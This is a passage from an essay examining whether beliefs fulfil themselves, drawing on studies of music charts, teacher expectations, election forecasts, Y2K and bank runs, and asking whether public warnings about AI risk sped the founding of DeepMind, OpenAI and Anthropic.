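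In the second experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts falsified the download counts. A first group of visitors produced a genuine ranking of 48 songs. Salganik and Watts then inverted it, giving the least popular song the download count of the most popular, and so on through the list. Some later visitors saw the inverted chart and others saw the true one, and the counts then grew normally. In all, 12,207 people took part.

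For most songs the false popularity became real. Songs given an undeserved lead kept attracting more downloads than they did under the true chart, and songs that had been pushed down attracted fewer. But the very best songs climbed back over time, so the inverted ranking as a whole did not come true. People also downloaded fewer songs overall when the chart was false, probably because many tried the supposed hits, disliked them and left.

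This manipulation was extreme, since no record company can falsify a whole market at once. It is also unclear how much of the distortion would have lasted with more visitors. The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt, in *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, describes how it might correct itself. If enough people ignore the crowd and pick what they think is best, their choices narrow the gap in popularity, which gives the next people less reason to follow the crowd. The better option can then rise from a small minority to the lead. In terms of the response function, only one ranking would then last, wherever the chart began.

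### Teachers and pupils

In the mid-1960s the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and the school principal Lenore Jacobson gave an intelligence test to the children at a Californian elementary school. They told the teachers that the test could identify children who were about to bloom, and named about a fifth of the pupils as such children, though they had picked them at random. A year later these children had gained 12.2 IQ points on average and the others 8.4. Most of the difference came from the first two grades.

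The result became famous as the Pygmalion effect, but the IQ test was poorly suited to young children. The psychologist Robert Thorndike pointed out that one class had an average IQ of 31 on the reasoning section before the experiment began, implausibly low for an ordinary class. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (Hill and Jones, 2021) reports that Rosenthal soon repeated the experiment at another school and found no effect. It also cites a review in which only slightly over a third of replications had a statistically significant result. Chance alone would produce about one in twenty, so the effect probably exists but is too small for most studies to detect.

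The psychologist Lee Jussim collected every quantitative study he knew of that measured how teachers' expectations affect pupils' achievement in ordinary classrooms, without deceiving the teachers. In *Chapter 13. Teacher Expectations* he reports effects between 0 and 0.4, mostly between 0.10 and 0.20. An effect of 0.1 means that a rise of one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) in a teacher's expectation raises the pupil's achievement by a tenth of a standard deviation. The average effect was 0.17, but only 0.07 when he gave larger studies more weight. He thinks small studies report larger effects because journals seldom publish a small study unless it finds a large effect.

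Hill and Jones had much more data, covering pupils in North Carolina's public schools from 2007 to 2013. Each year teachers rated every pupil's mastery of a subject on a four-level scale, without knowing the pupil's score on the state test. A teacher may expect more of a pupil because the pupil is good, so Hill and Jones measured how optimistic each teacher was from her ratings in other years, and compared the same pupil's results under more and less optimistic teachers. Expecting one level more of a pupil raised the pupil's score by about 0.07 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil in the middle of a group of a hundred past about three others. The gain lasted into later years only for pupils who kept the same teacher.

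Jussim, in *Chapter 14. Do Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Accumulate or Dissipate?*, names four studies that tested whether the effects of teachers' expectations build up, as a pupil who does slightly better impresses the next teacher, who then expects more. None found that the effects accumulated, and all found some sign of fading. This is unsurprising, because each further round would add little. If the first teacher's high expectations raise achievement by 0.2, and the second teacher raises her expectations by that full 0.2, the second round adds only 0.04 (0.2 × 0.2).

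The strongest case for large effects is a review by Rubie-Davies and Hattie, *The powerful impact of teacher expectations* (2025). They argue that averages hide differences between teachers. For example, they report a very large gap in outcomes, 0.87 standard deviations, between pupils whose teachers expected every pupil to make large gains and pupils whose teachers expected little of the whole class. But the teachers with high expectations also spent more time teaching, explained concepts more carefully and asked everyone harder questions. Their optimism may have caused some of this, but good teachers may also be optimistic because their pupils usually do well.

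Jussim also argues, in *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality*, that expectations in general match reality mainly because people have judged it correctly, the possibility that Biggs's test is meant to exclude. He allows for exceptions, though more tentatively, because studies have found unusually strong self-fulfilling effects among pupils who carry some stigma, such as poverty or a record of low achievement.

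### Election forecasts

A forecast that a candidate will win could help her by attracting people who like to back winners, or hurt her by persuading her supporters that they needn't vote. Westwood and colleagues studied the second possibility in a survey of 4,151 Americans, describing the same imaginary race in different ways. People who read that a candidate would get 55% of the vote expected her to get 56.5%. People who read the equivalent forecast that she had an 87% chance of winning expected her to get 64.6%.

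The researchers then had 1,171 people play an election game for money. In each of five rounds, players could pay one dollar to vote for their team. Players gained two dollars if their team won and lost two if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a forecast that the researchers had secretly chosen at random. A forecast chance of winning 20 percentage points away from even lowered voting by 3.4 points, and one 40 points away lowered it by 6.9. The forecast share of the vote had no detectable effect.

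Those are large effects for politics. In 2016 forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a chance of between 70% and 99%, and she lost Pennsylvania by 0.7 points, a gap she would have closed with about 1.5% more votes. But a fall in turnout changes the winner only if one side loses more votes than the other, and in the game the researchers found no evidence that players on the favoured team were more likely to stay at home than their opponents. Their argument that forecasts may have hurt Clinton is therefore plausible but unproven, and relies on other evidence, chiefly that the forecasts reached liberal audiences more and that Democrats were unusually confident that year.

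Evidence from real elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 points lower when people voted after the release of mainland exit polls, and so had good reason to think the contest was over. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017), in *One in a Million*, tested something closer to ordinary campaign news by showing Americans different polls before state elections for governor. The polls changed people's beliefs about how close the race was, but did not make them more or less likely to vote.

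Polls may matter more when voters have little else to go on. A commenter on *About those claims that the election forecasts hurt the Democrats in November* (2021), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, argues that polls influence voters more in primaries, where several similar candidates compete and party labels don't help. A voter who likes three candidates equally has a good reason to choose whichever of them can win.

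### Daydreams and effort

Verdon's most modest claim was that optimism improves a person's own prospects. The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has studied this since around 1990. She distinguishes positive expectations, which are judgements that success is likely, from positive fantasies, in which a person enjoys imagining success however likely it is.

In a 1991 study, Gabriele Oettingen and Thomas Wadden followed 25 women through a year-long weight-loss programme. Women who expected to succeed lost about 26 pounds more than those who didn't, but those with the most positive daydreams about being slim lost about 24 pounds less than those with more negative ones. Oettingen and Doris Mayer found a similar pattern in 2002 among university graduates looking for work. Those who fantasised most about their future jobs sent fewer applications, received fewer offers and earned less two years later.

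These studies only observed people, so the daydreamers may have differed in other ways. Heather Kappes and Oettingen therefore ran experiments in 2011 that prompted some participants to have positive fantasies. Those participants' blood pressure fell, which the researchers took as a sign that they were less ready to make an effort. The experiments were small, and a drop in blood pressure is weak evidence about how a person's career will go.

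Expectations did correlate with success, but that may be because the women and the graduates knew their own chances. *Forecasted economic change and the self-fulfilling prophecy in economic decision-making* (Petropoulos Petalas, van Schie and Hendriks Vettehen, 2017) avoided this problem by changing people's expectations directly. Its 40 participants earned money by pumping up a balloon on a screen, and lost it if the balloon burst. Messages saying that the odds might get better or worse changed how far people pumped and how much they earned, although the odds stayed the same. A forecast can therefore change people's results by changing how much risk they take, at least in a game where results depend mostly on risk-taking.

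Oettingen recommends imagining the success and then the main obstacle to it. A 2021 meta-analysis by Guoxia Wang and colleagues covered 21 studies in which people did this and also planned how to deal with the obstacle. The combination improved their progress by about a third of a standard deviation on average, though that figure may be too high for the same reason as the results of the early studies of teachers.

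In 2014, Oettingen, Timur Sevincer and others also reported that the more positively American newspaper articles wrote about the economic future during the financial crisis, the more the stock market fell in the following weeks. Similarly, more positive presidential inaugural addresses since 1933 were followed by weaker growth and employment. There were only about twenty speeches, and presidents may sound more cheerful when the country is in trouble. But if national optimism worked as Verdon says, more positive articles and speeches should precede better economic results.

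### The Year 2000 bug

Warnings about the millennium bug are the best-known example of warnings that may have prevented the failures they predicted on a global scale, by prompting repairs. The consulting firm Gartner estimated the worldwide cost of the repairs at between 300 and 600 billion dollars.

People who think the Y2K warning was exaggerated point to those who did little. Italy started late and Russia spent a tiny fraction of what the United States did, but neither country had serious trouble. The American government had been worried enough to let non-essential staff leave its embassy in Moscow before New Year. The economist John Quiggin, who reviewed the episode in 2005, noted that many small businesses and American schools had also done little and had little difficulty. He concluded that repairing most systems after they failed would have been cheaper.

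Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries relied less on computers and bought much of their software from foreign companies that had already fixed it. They also benefited from everyone else's repairs, so their good luck doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had made any. Some of the remaining faults were serious. A laboratory computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong result in a screening test for Down's syndrome. The United States lost information from some of its spy satellites for several days.

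The dispute is about how likely disaster would have been if nobody had given a warning, and no country went without one. Both sides are probably partly right. The engineers who fixed banking and telephone systems prevented real failures, but much of the spending on less important machines was unnecessary.

The CCRU thought the spending alone made the Y2K bug a disaster for capitalism. But even Gartner's higher figure was only about 2% of one year's world output, spread over several years, and some of the money went on new computers that companies would soon have needed anyway.

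### When belief is enough

Runs that destroy a sound bank because of a rumour, like the one Merton described, seem to be rare, though they should be the clearest case of belief alone bringing something about. In *Failing Banks*, the economists Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner studied the accounts of most American commercial banks from 1863 to 2024. Banks that failed had typically been losing money on their loans for some time, and their published accounts made the failures quite predictable. Runs were common before the government began insuring deposits in the 1930s, but they mostly struck banks that were already weak. Silicon Valley Bank, too, had made heavy losses on bonds before its customers tried to withdraw 42 billion dollars in one day in March 2023.

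Belief has the most influence where people have little information except what others say or do. Buyers of GOAT had no profits to examine, and visitors to the music site had never heard of the bands. In 1984 Stephen Raudenbush tested this directly by comparing 18 experiments that had given teachers false information about their pupils' promise. The false information raised pupils' IQ scores when the teachers had known them for a week or less, but had almost no effect when they had known them for more than two weeks, because by then the teachers had formed their own opinions.

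The effects fade for a similar reason, as people learn more. Listeners hear the songs, and each new teacher sees the pupil's work for herself. Buyers of a coin have nothing comparable to examine, but its price falls when new buyers run out.

When an outcome doesn't depend directly on what people believe, belief can affect it only through what they do. Belief can therefore bring it about only if the outcome is possible and was held back by a lack of effort or money. That was probably true for some of the graduates looking for jobs, but they still had to send applications, and those who most enjoyed imagining the job sent fewer.

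## Does it follow that people should choose optimism?

Even where belief has a measurable effect, people may have no good reason to choose their beliefs for the sake of it. Verdon thinks they do, since he tells people who worry about AI to stop thinking about it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What people believe about the future affects what happens.
2. Dwelling on a bad outcome makes it more likely, and expecting a good outcome makes that more likely.
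3. So people who want a good future should stop dwelling on the bad outcome and expect the good one.

Beliefs certainly affect some outcomes, such as bank runs and the price of a coin. The effects are often small, but Verdon can fairly reply that people should be optimistic if optimism has no downside and makes a good future even slightly more likely. Optimism does have a downside, however, if optimists take fewer precautions. The argument therefore depends on whether worrying about a danger makes it more likely or helps to prevent it.

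### Does worrying bring the danger closer?

Verdon's own examples are research on dangerous viruses and the training of AI models for hacking. In both, people's actions would cause the harm, but people with the same worry may act in opposite ways. In 2011 two teams of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, partly to learn whether it might one day cause a human pandemic. Verdon has this behaviour in mind. But the scientists who objected also feared a pandemic, and in 2014 the American government stopped funding such experiments for about three years.

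The hacking example has a similar difficulty, because nobody can design a defence without thinking about attacks. Verdon told John Greer, who joined Hsu in the interview, that the antidote to harmful AI is better AI, which can strengthen computer and biological systems in a "cat and mouse game" between attack and defence.

Verdon told Fridman that when people say AI will destroy humanity, he asks them to trace the chain of events and give a probability for each link. The request is reasonable, and it applies equally to his own claim, which requires worry to lead someone to start a dangerous project, the project to go wrong, and the accident to become a catastrophe. He gives no probability for any of these links.

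Verdon also gave Hsu an example that works against him. An anxious onlooker sees a water bottle at the edge of a table and wants to remove the uncertainty about what will happen to it. She would presumably move the bottle, which makes a spill less likely. Verdon complains that such people prefer an outcome they can control to a risk that might turn out well. He is arguing that caution gives up too much, which assumes that caution works. Later in the interview he imagined a stagnant civilisation that persuades itself it needn't think about asteroids, until one wipes it out.

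Worry can have both effects Verdon describes only if warnings are too weak to stop a technology but strong enough to push it in a bad direction. Whether this is true of AI depends on how people respond to warnings. Psychologists have studied these responses mostly for health warnings. A 2015 meta-analysis led by Melanie Tannenbaum combined 127 papers on frightening messages, with more than 27,000 participants. On average, the messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour about 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction, and the researchers found no conditions under which the messages reliably backfired.

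Verdon's best reply is that AI differs from smoking because a frightened smoker can quit, while most people who hear a warning about AI have no obvious way to act on it. The few who can act include people who want to build the AI in question. This is a fair objection to generalising from health campaigns, but it doesn't show whether warnings about AI make the feared outcome more or less likely, so Verdon would still need evidence specific to AI.

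### Can a feared outcome be a goal?

Verdon relies on Friston's idea that brains steer the world towards their beliefs about it, but in active inference the beliefs that guide action are preferences. *A Bayesian Account of Generalist and Specialist Formation* gives the example of a woman at home. She "should not expect" an intruder in her kitchen, because an intruder would threaten her life, so she locks the door.

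Theorists call the gap between forecast and preferred outcomes the plan's risk. Written out in full, it is

$$\text{risk}(\pi) = \sum_o q(o \mid \pi)\,\ln\frac{q(o \mid \pi)}{p(o)}.$$

Suppose her preferences $p$ assign a probability of 0.01 to an intruder and 0.99 to no intruder. Her forecast $q$ is a 30% chance of an intruder if she leaves the door unlocked and 5% if she locks it. The risk is then about 0.78 for the unlocked door and 0.04 for the locked one, so she locks it. If she becomes gloomier and puts the chance with an unlocked door at 60%, the risk of leaving it unlocked rises to about 2.1, which gives her a stronger reason to lock it.

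To get Verdon's result, we have to change $p$. If her preferences also give an intruder a probability of 0.3, leaving the door unlocked has a risk of zero and locking it has a risk of 0.2, so she leaves it unlocked. This is mathematically valid, since $p$ can be any distribution. But a woman with those preferences isn't afraid of intruders in any ordinary sense.

In Friston's own work, an agent's prior preferences guide its choice of plans. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), which he co-wrote, describes plans as more probable if they bring about states that fit those preferences. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) adds that a modeller generally has to specify the preferences in advance, because the agents usually can't learn what they should do.

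Verdon could appeal to three things, the first of which is indifference. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) treats an agent with no preference about something as preferring whatever it predicts, which makes the risk zero. An indifferent person might drift towards whatever she forecasts, but people who warn about AI are hardly indifferent.

Learning is more promising. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, some of the prior beliefs that make a state surprising are innate, such as an aversion to dehydration, while experience shapes others. Someone who has lived through years of chaos might come to treat it as normal and act in ways that keep it going. Perhaps years of reading about AI disaster could have a similar effect. But reading about a disaster normally teaches people to forecast it, and Verdon offers no evidence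 that it also teaches them to treat it as normal.

The third is curiosity. Besides keeping risk low, Friston's agents favour plans that reduce uncertainty, as when someone switches on a light in a dark room. Curiosity explains the behaviour of Verdon's virologists better than fear does, since an agent may approach a danger to learn about it. This is a problem for Verdon's argument, because he claims curiosity for his own side. He told Greer that people in e/acc "want information gain", while the doomers are anxious and try to protect themselves against disasters.

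The principle describes how things behave and doesn't recommend an attitude. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), another paper Friston co-wrote, derives it for anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings, and concludes only that such things will "look as if" they are minimising risk. This applies to pessimists who stay alive as well as to optimists.

### If progress is inevitable

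The argument for optimism is also hard to reconcile with e/acc's claim that progress is inevitable. Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes the movement's manifesto as saying that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". Yet the founders' *Notes* list helping the process accelerate as one of e/acc's goals, and it isn't obvious why a process that cannot be stopped needs help.

Ancient philosophers called this puzzle the lazy argument. If fate has already settled that a sick man will recover, he needn't call a doctor. The Stoic Chrysippus replied that fate may have settled both things together, so that the man recovers because he calls the doctor. Verdon could say the same about progress, which may be inevitable because there will always be people like him pushing for it. But perhaps civilisations also keep progressing because somebody always notices the dangers in time and warns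 the rest. So even if progress is inevitable in this way, that gives nobody a reason to prefer optimism to worry.

The other answer, which makes the best sense of Verdon's remarks to Hsu, is that the long-run direction is fixed but the path isn't. On this view, people's beliefs can change the path, as they can cause a bank run, but they can't change the destination any more than they can change when Halley's comet returns.

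This is consistent, but it removes the reason for not talking about disaster. Warnings about AI are mostly about the path, in particular whether the people now alive will survive it. A galaxy full of machines capturing starlight would count as progress by Verdon's measure even if the machines had killed everyone. Someone could accept all his physics and still try to prevent that.

Verdon doesn't treat the destination as quite fixed either. He and Hsu agreed that a world government could hold AI back if it controlled every computer on the planet, and this is the future he most wants to avoid. His real argument seems to be that anyone who slows down will lose to a competitor who doesn't. That incentive may well make progress hard to stop, but governments sometimes manage to change incentives by agreement.

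The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *Our Future Is Being Devoured By Feral Thought Experiments*, objects to reasoning back from a future that people think they already know. He thinks many writers on AI mistake thought experiments for predictions and so lose sight of the choices available. His targets include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and *AI 2027*, a scenario by forecasters who fear catastrophe. Verdon similarly complains that the doomers have only one model of the future. But effective accelerationism claims to know the future from the laws of thermodynamics, so it is open to Farrell's objection as well.

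### The climber and the shipowner

Philosophers argued about useful beliefs long before the current debate over AI. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship. He doubts that it is seaworthy, but repairs would be expensive, so he talks himself out of his doubts and watches it leave without worry. When it sinks, he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him responsible for the deaths even though his belief was sincere, because he had no right to hold it on the evidence he had. Clifford adds that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

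Clifford concluded that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence." According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2022), he seems to have used "evidence" to mean whatever bears on whether the belief is true. The comfort or profit a belief brings would not count.

The American philosopher William James thought that this rule could be fatal. In a passage that *Self-Verifying Beliefs* reprints, he imagines a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a terrible leap of a kind he has never tried. Confidence will "nerve" the climber's feet for the jump. If he has just read Clifford's essay and thinks it sinful to act on an untested assumption, he will hesitate until he is exhausted, and then fall.

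Suppose the climber's chance of clearing the gap is $0.3 + 0.5c$, where $c$ is how likely he thinks he is to succeed. The only accurate belief is 0.6, since $0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.6$. If he is certain of success, his chance rises to 0.8. Certainty exaggerates his chance but makes him safer, so following Clifford's rule would lower his chance by 20 percentage points. For other leaps, confidence and accuracy may not conflict. If believing he had a 90% chance gave him a 90% chance, Clifford could hardly object.

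Verdon resembles the climber when he talks about his company. Nobody could have had strong evidence in advance that his chips would work, and he might not have tried without confidence. But confidence doesn't make a ship safer, and the emigrants had no say in the risk the owner took. A company that releases a dangerous AI because it is optimistic about the future looks more like the shipowner. The shipowner could also have paid for repairs, while the climber had no alternative, though overconfidence may have led him onto the ledge in the first place.

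Verdon's best reply is that making AI safe takes work, and people do the work only if they think it can succeed. A researcher who is certain of doom may give up, and then her pessimism has made things worse. This is a good argument against despair. But a researcher can be confident that the danger is avoidable only if she accepts that it exists. The engineers who fixed the Y2K bug believed both that the danger was real and that they could avoid it.

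In *The Will to Believe*, an 1896 lecture about religious faith, William James was more careful than people who quote the climber tend to be. He allowed feelings to settle a question only when the evidence couldn't, and when the choice was live, forced (impossible to avoid) and momentous. A choice isn't momentous if people can reverse it later. His example is a chemist who believes in a hypothesis enough to spend a year testing it, and who loses only the year if the tests prove nothing. In most decisions about AI, unlike the climber's leap, people can wait, test or compromise, and evidence keeps arriving. James's conditions may apply to irreversible decisions, but those are also the ones where being wrong does the most harm.

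### Believing on purpose

Even if optimism would be useful, it isn't clear that anyone can adopt it by deciding to. Bernard Williams argued in *Deciding to Believe* (1973) that belief aims at truth, and that someone who knew he could acquire a belief at will, whether or not it was true, could hardly regard it as a belief about the world. Most people would find that they can't make themselves believe they are on the Moon, even for a large reward.

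Oya (2018), in *W. K. Clifford and William James on Doxastic Norms*, points out that Clifford and James both assume that people can sometimes choose their beliefs. If nobody can, he concludes, there are no duties about what to believe, and both Clifford's rule and James's permission fail. An instruction to expect a good future would fail for the same reason.

Most philosophers regard Williams's argument as a failure, according to Buckareff, though he offers another argument against direct control of belief. Rik Peels, in *Believing at Will Is Possible* (2015), finds an exception in self-fulfilling beliefs. Someone who knows that a claim will be true if she believes it and false if she doesn't can choose to believe it without giving up on truth. E/acc would like optimism about AI to be such a belief. But the believer needs good reason to think that her belief will be enough to make the claim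 true, and no single person's optimism is enough to make AI go well.

Verdon can avoid much of this by separating two pieces of advice. People may be unable to expect a good future on command, but they can stop reading about disaster and find more cheerful company. Pascal gave similar advice in the seventeenth century to people who wanted to believe in God, telling them to behave like believers and wait for faith to follow. But Clifford had already objected to this indirect approach. He blamed his shipowner for coming to a belief by pushing his doubts aside.

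Hope may achieve most of what Verdon wants from belief. To hope for something, a person has to want it and think it possible, but she doesn't have to think it likely. Hope is enough for James's chemist to spend his year in the laboratory. Verdon made a similar point about his chips when he told Hsu that he thinks they will succeed, but that "whether it works out or not, some people have to do it", because nobody knows what might be just around the corner. An investor who backs a hundred companies and expects ninety to fail is thinking the same way.

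Unlike someone who is certain, a person who hopes still has a reason to buy insurance. Similarly, the people who did well in Oettingen's studies thought about obstacles as well as success. But hope may not be enough for the climber, if he needs to feel sure to jump well, or for a founder whose investors can tell that she has doubts. Acting as if something were true can also be dangerous, because a man who walks onto ice that is too thin will fall through whether or not he believes it will hold.

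### What would count against a hyperstition?

Verdon can credit optimism if AI turns out well and blame the people who dwelt on disaster if it turns out badly. If a promised technology never arrives, he can say that too few people believed in it. Land's remark that hyperstitions work only in favourable circumstances can be used to explain away failures in the same way. People who give warnings can do something similar by saying that a disaster didn't happen because the warning prevented it, as the Y2K dispute shows.

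One bank run is enough to show that some ideas make themselves real, and no number of failures could refute that claim. Verdon makes the broader claim that "we tend to hyperstition the outcomes we think about", which is testable because it describes a tendency. A test would require recording in advance which idea was spreading, how many people believed it, what should happen and by when, and then counting the failures along with the successes. Most coins launched on Pump.fun would count as failures. Verdon also says he talked about agency and then acquired it, but nobody has counted the people who talked about agency and didn't acquire it.

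His views on prediction make the claim even harder to support. He declined to give Fridman a probability of doom because the world is chaotic and small uncertainties grow exponentially with time. If so, nobody can know whether a worried essay published today makes a disaster thirty years away more or less likely. He could answer that he is judging only the general direction, but the people he criticises usually claim no more than that. In the same conversation he said that authoritarian control of AI was much more likely than disasters like those in *The Terminator*, so he sometimes thinks the likelihood of future outcomes can be compared.

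Verdon set a good standard for settling this when he complained to Hsu that people who argue only in words can easily hide bad assumptions, whereas physics has to "make contact with reality". He also said that people find it easier to reject evidence against their worldview than to revise it. He meant engineers who doubt his chips, but it is equally true of people who believe in hyperstition.

### The best case for optimism

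A defender of e/acc would do better to drop the claim that worry causes disaster and argue that builders need to act before they know whether something will work. Nobody has strong evidence that the first machine of its kind will work, so if everyone obeyed Clifford strictly, few people would try to build one. The economists Antonio Bernardo and Ivo Welch argued in 2001 that overconfident entrepreneurs can be useful to everyone else because they follow their own judgement when other people would copy the crowd. Society learns from these entrepreneurs' discoveries even if most of them lose money.

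This supports Verdon's taste for variety and experiment, and it doesn't require a whole society to be optimistic, since a few bold people are enough. It also depends on failures hurting mainly the people who took the risk, as when a chip company goes bankrupt. An experiment that did irreversible harm to everybody would leave no crowd to learn from it.

Optimism can also help people act together. In *The Will to Believe*, James describes a few bandits who can rob a train full of passengers because the bandits can count on one another, while each passenger expects to be shot if he resists alone. If every passenger believed that the rest would rise with him, they would all rise, and nobody would try to rob trains. Here a shared belief in success can make itself true, as in the models with two correct forecasts. Engineers and investors face a similar problem when a technology is worth building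 only if others build the parts that go with it. But James's passengers can see the danger and don't trust one another to act, and ignoring the robbery wouldn't give them that trust.

Finally, a debate in which everyone is pessimistic may need an optimist. Verdon told Hsu that when he came to the Bay Area every AI laboratory was a "doomer lab", and that people there reinforced each other's gloom as if they were all repeating the same prompt. The New Atlantis also described accelerationism as an overdue corrective. Verdon exaggerated, since those laboratories were busy building AI, but groups whose members already agree tend to become more extreme. A dissenter can help such a group even when he is wrong, because the others have to give their reasons.

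The need for a counterweight gives some people a reason to argue the optimistic side while the debate is lopsided, but it doesn't give everyone a reason to become optimistic. Verdon partly accepts this. He told Hsu that the debate has reached the stage of synthesis, and he later told Greer that some AI regulation may eventually be acceptable, though he opposes all current proposals.

Verdon's counterweight also makes it harder for listeners to learn what is true, because he deliberately took a more extreme position than he held. If his opponents did the same, a listener could find the truth by averaging the two positions only if both sides exaggerated equally, which she can't check. Someone trying to decide how dangerous AI is, or whether to invest in it, needs to know what well-informed people actually expect. The more of them choose their forecasts for their effect on listeners, the less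 she can learn by asking them.

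## Have warnings about AI hastened its development?

Warnings about AI probably hastened its development, because several of the people who founded and paid for the leading laboratories were acting on them. The size of the effect is much harder to estimate, because chips were getting faster anyway, large companies were already hiring AI researchers, and nobody can observe how the 2010s would have gone without the warnings.

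People who warn about AI usually claim that it will be immensely powerful and that humans may lose control of it. Someone who believes only the first claim may see a great opportunity. Someone who believes both may decide that, if AI is coming anyway, a careful person should build it first. Either might found or invest in a laboratory, which would give its rivals a reason to hurry. Governments may then join in because they fear other governments.

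### Who founded and funded the laboratories

When Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010, few investors would consider a company that wanted to build a machine as intelligent as a person. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines, and in 2011 he said AI was the danger that worried him most this century. DT Next's *Doomsdai*, a profile of Yudkowsky, reports that Yudkowsky introduced the founders to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel. Alton's *The end is nigh* describes this as their introduction to their first funder. Thiel had also given early money to Yudkowsky's institute, according to New Statesman (2025). The people who feared superintelligent AI and the people who wanted to build it belonged to the same small circle, and some, like Legg, were in both groups.

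OpenAI began partly as a response to DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. Sam Altman wrote on his blog in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he told Elon Musk, who had been giving similar warnings, in an email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others launched OpenAI seven months later. The email, which became public through a lawsuit, is the best evidence for the proposed route because it links the danger, the rival and the new laboratory in a few lines.

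In February 2023 Altman posted on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can. He called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start OpenAI" and suggested that he might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. Altman was probably teasing, since TIME (2023) reports that Yudkowsky had put humanity's chance of survival at zero the year before and had decided to spend his time telling people not to build such machines. But the remark fits what Altman was writing in earnest in 2015.

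Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, saying that they would put safety first. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and a major funder of research on AI risk, led the first funding round of $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook and a major donor to effective altruist causes, also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist, bought about $500 million of shares in 2022. Amazon and Google later invested billions, so the investors worried about AI risk mattered mainly at the start. Even then, Anthropic could probably have raised the money from ordinary venture capitalists, as other companies founded by former OpenAI staff have done.

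People inside the movement have said much the same as Verdon. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) quotes a commenter on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, who wrote that the movement played "a pretty substantial role" in founding all three laboratories. The commenter added that it had a large effect on how soon powerful AI will arrive, and that a world without the three might be better. People seldom admit to things they haven't done, but members of a movement also tend to overrate its importance. The economist Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution, thought the comment insightful and congratulated the movement on its influence.

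### Safety research that improved the product

Verdon's remark to Hsu that AI companies recruited through a "cult" is partly true. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism, advertised jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic to its readers. But many of the recruits joined because they hoped to make AI safe, and some of their bosses shared that hope. Verdon's account requires only that the recruiting had the effect he describes, not that anyone tricked the recruits.

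In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj, who joined effective altruism in about 2013, names two pieces of work by researchers worried about AI that turned out to be essential to modern chatbots. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Paul Christiano, Amodei and others published in 2017 as a way of getting machines to do what people want. People compare two outputs and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model then practises until the second rates its outputs highly. In the original experiments, a simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, and in 2022 it reported that its testers preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but hadn't been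 trained this way.

The other is the discovery of scaling laws. In January 2020 a team at OpenAI, led by the physicist Jared Kaplan and including Amodei, reported that a language model's average error falls smoothly as its makers use more computing power. If $C$ is the amount of computing, the error is roughly proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, so ten times the computing reduces it by about 11%. This is a small improvement for the money, but a company could now estimate how good a model would be before paying for it. According to the journalist Karen Hao, whom henryaj quotes, Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand Nvidia chips to OpenAI, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for a single language model. Many of his colleagues doubted that it would work or wanted to go more gradually.

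Few people who were worried about AI objected at the time. *What just happened?* is an essay on how "alignment research" at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic turned towards making models more capable. Its writer admits to having once voted down an earlier post on the subject, probably out of fear that it would alienate OpenAI. The writer isn't sure that speeding up AI has been bad for the world.

### Would it have happened anyway?

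Much of what made the AI boom possible had nothing to do with the warnings. Nvidia developed its chips for video games. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students used two of those chips to train a program that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and within months Google, Microsoft and Baidu were bidding to hire all three researchers. In 2017 Google researchers working on translation invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a team at Baidu published evidence that error falls predictably as scale increases, about two years before OpenAI's paper. Somebody would have tried a very large language model sooner or later, even without the warnings.

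After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, demand drove AI development more than anything else. Analysts estimated that ChatGPT had a hundred million users within two months. Investors no longer needed a theory about superintelligence to see that people wanted the product.

The warnings must have mattered most before then, if at all. Google announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but didn't open it to the public. Anthropic also had a chatbot but offered it only as a private preview, as henryaj notes. Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's managers rushed ChatGPT out partly because they had heard about Anthropic's chatbot. If so, a company founded by people worried about AI set off the boom partly because it feared another such company, which was holding its own chatbot back.

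But OpenAI was only slightly ahead. Meta had put a large language model called Galactica online two weeks before ChatGPT and withdrawn it after three days of ridicule. Google, Meta and every start-up are very unlikely to have all waited another ten years. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, a delay of one to four years seems a fair guess, though a less certain one because Meta and Google had learned from OpenAI's results.

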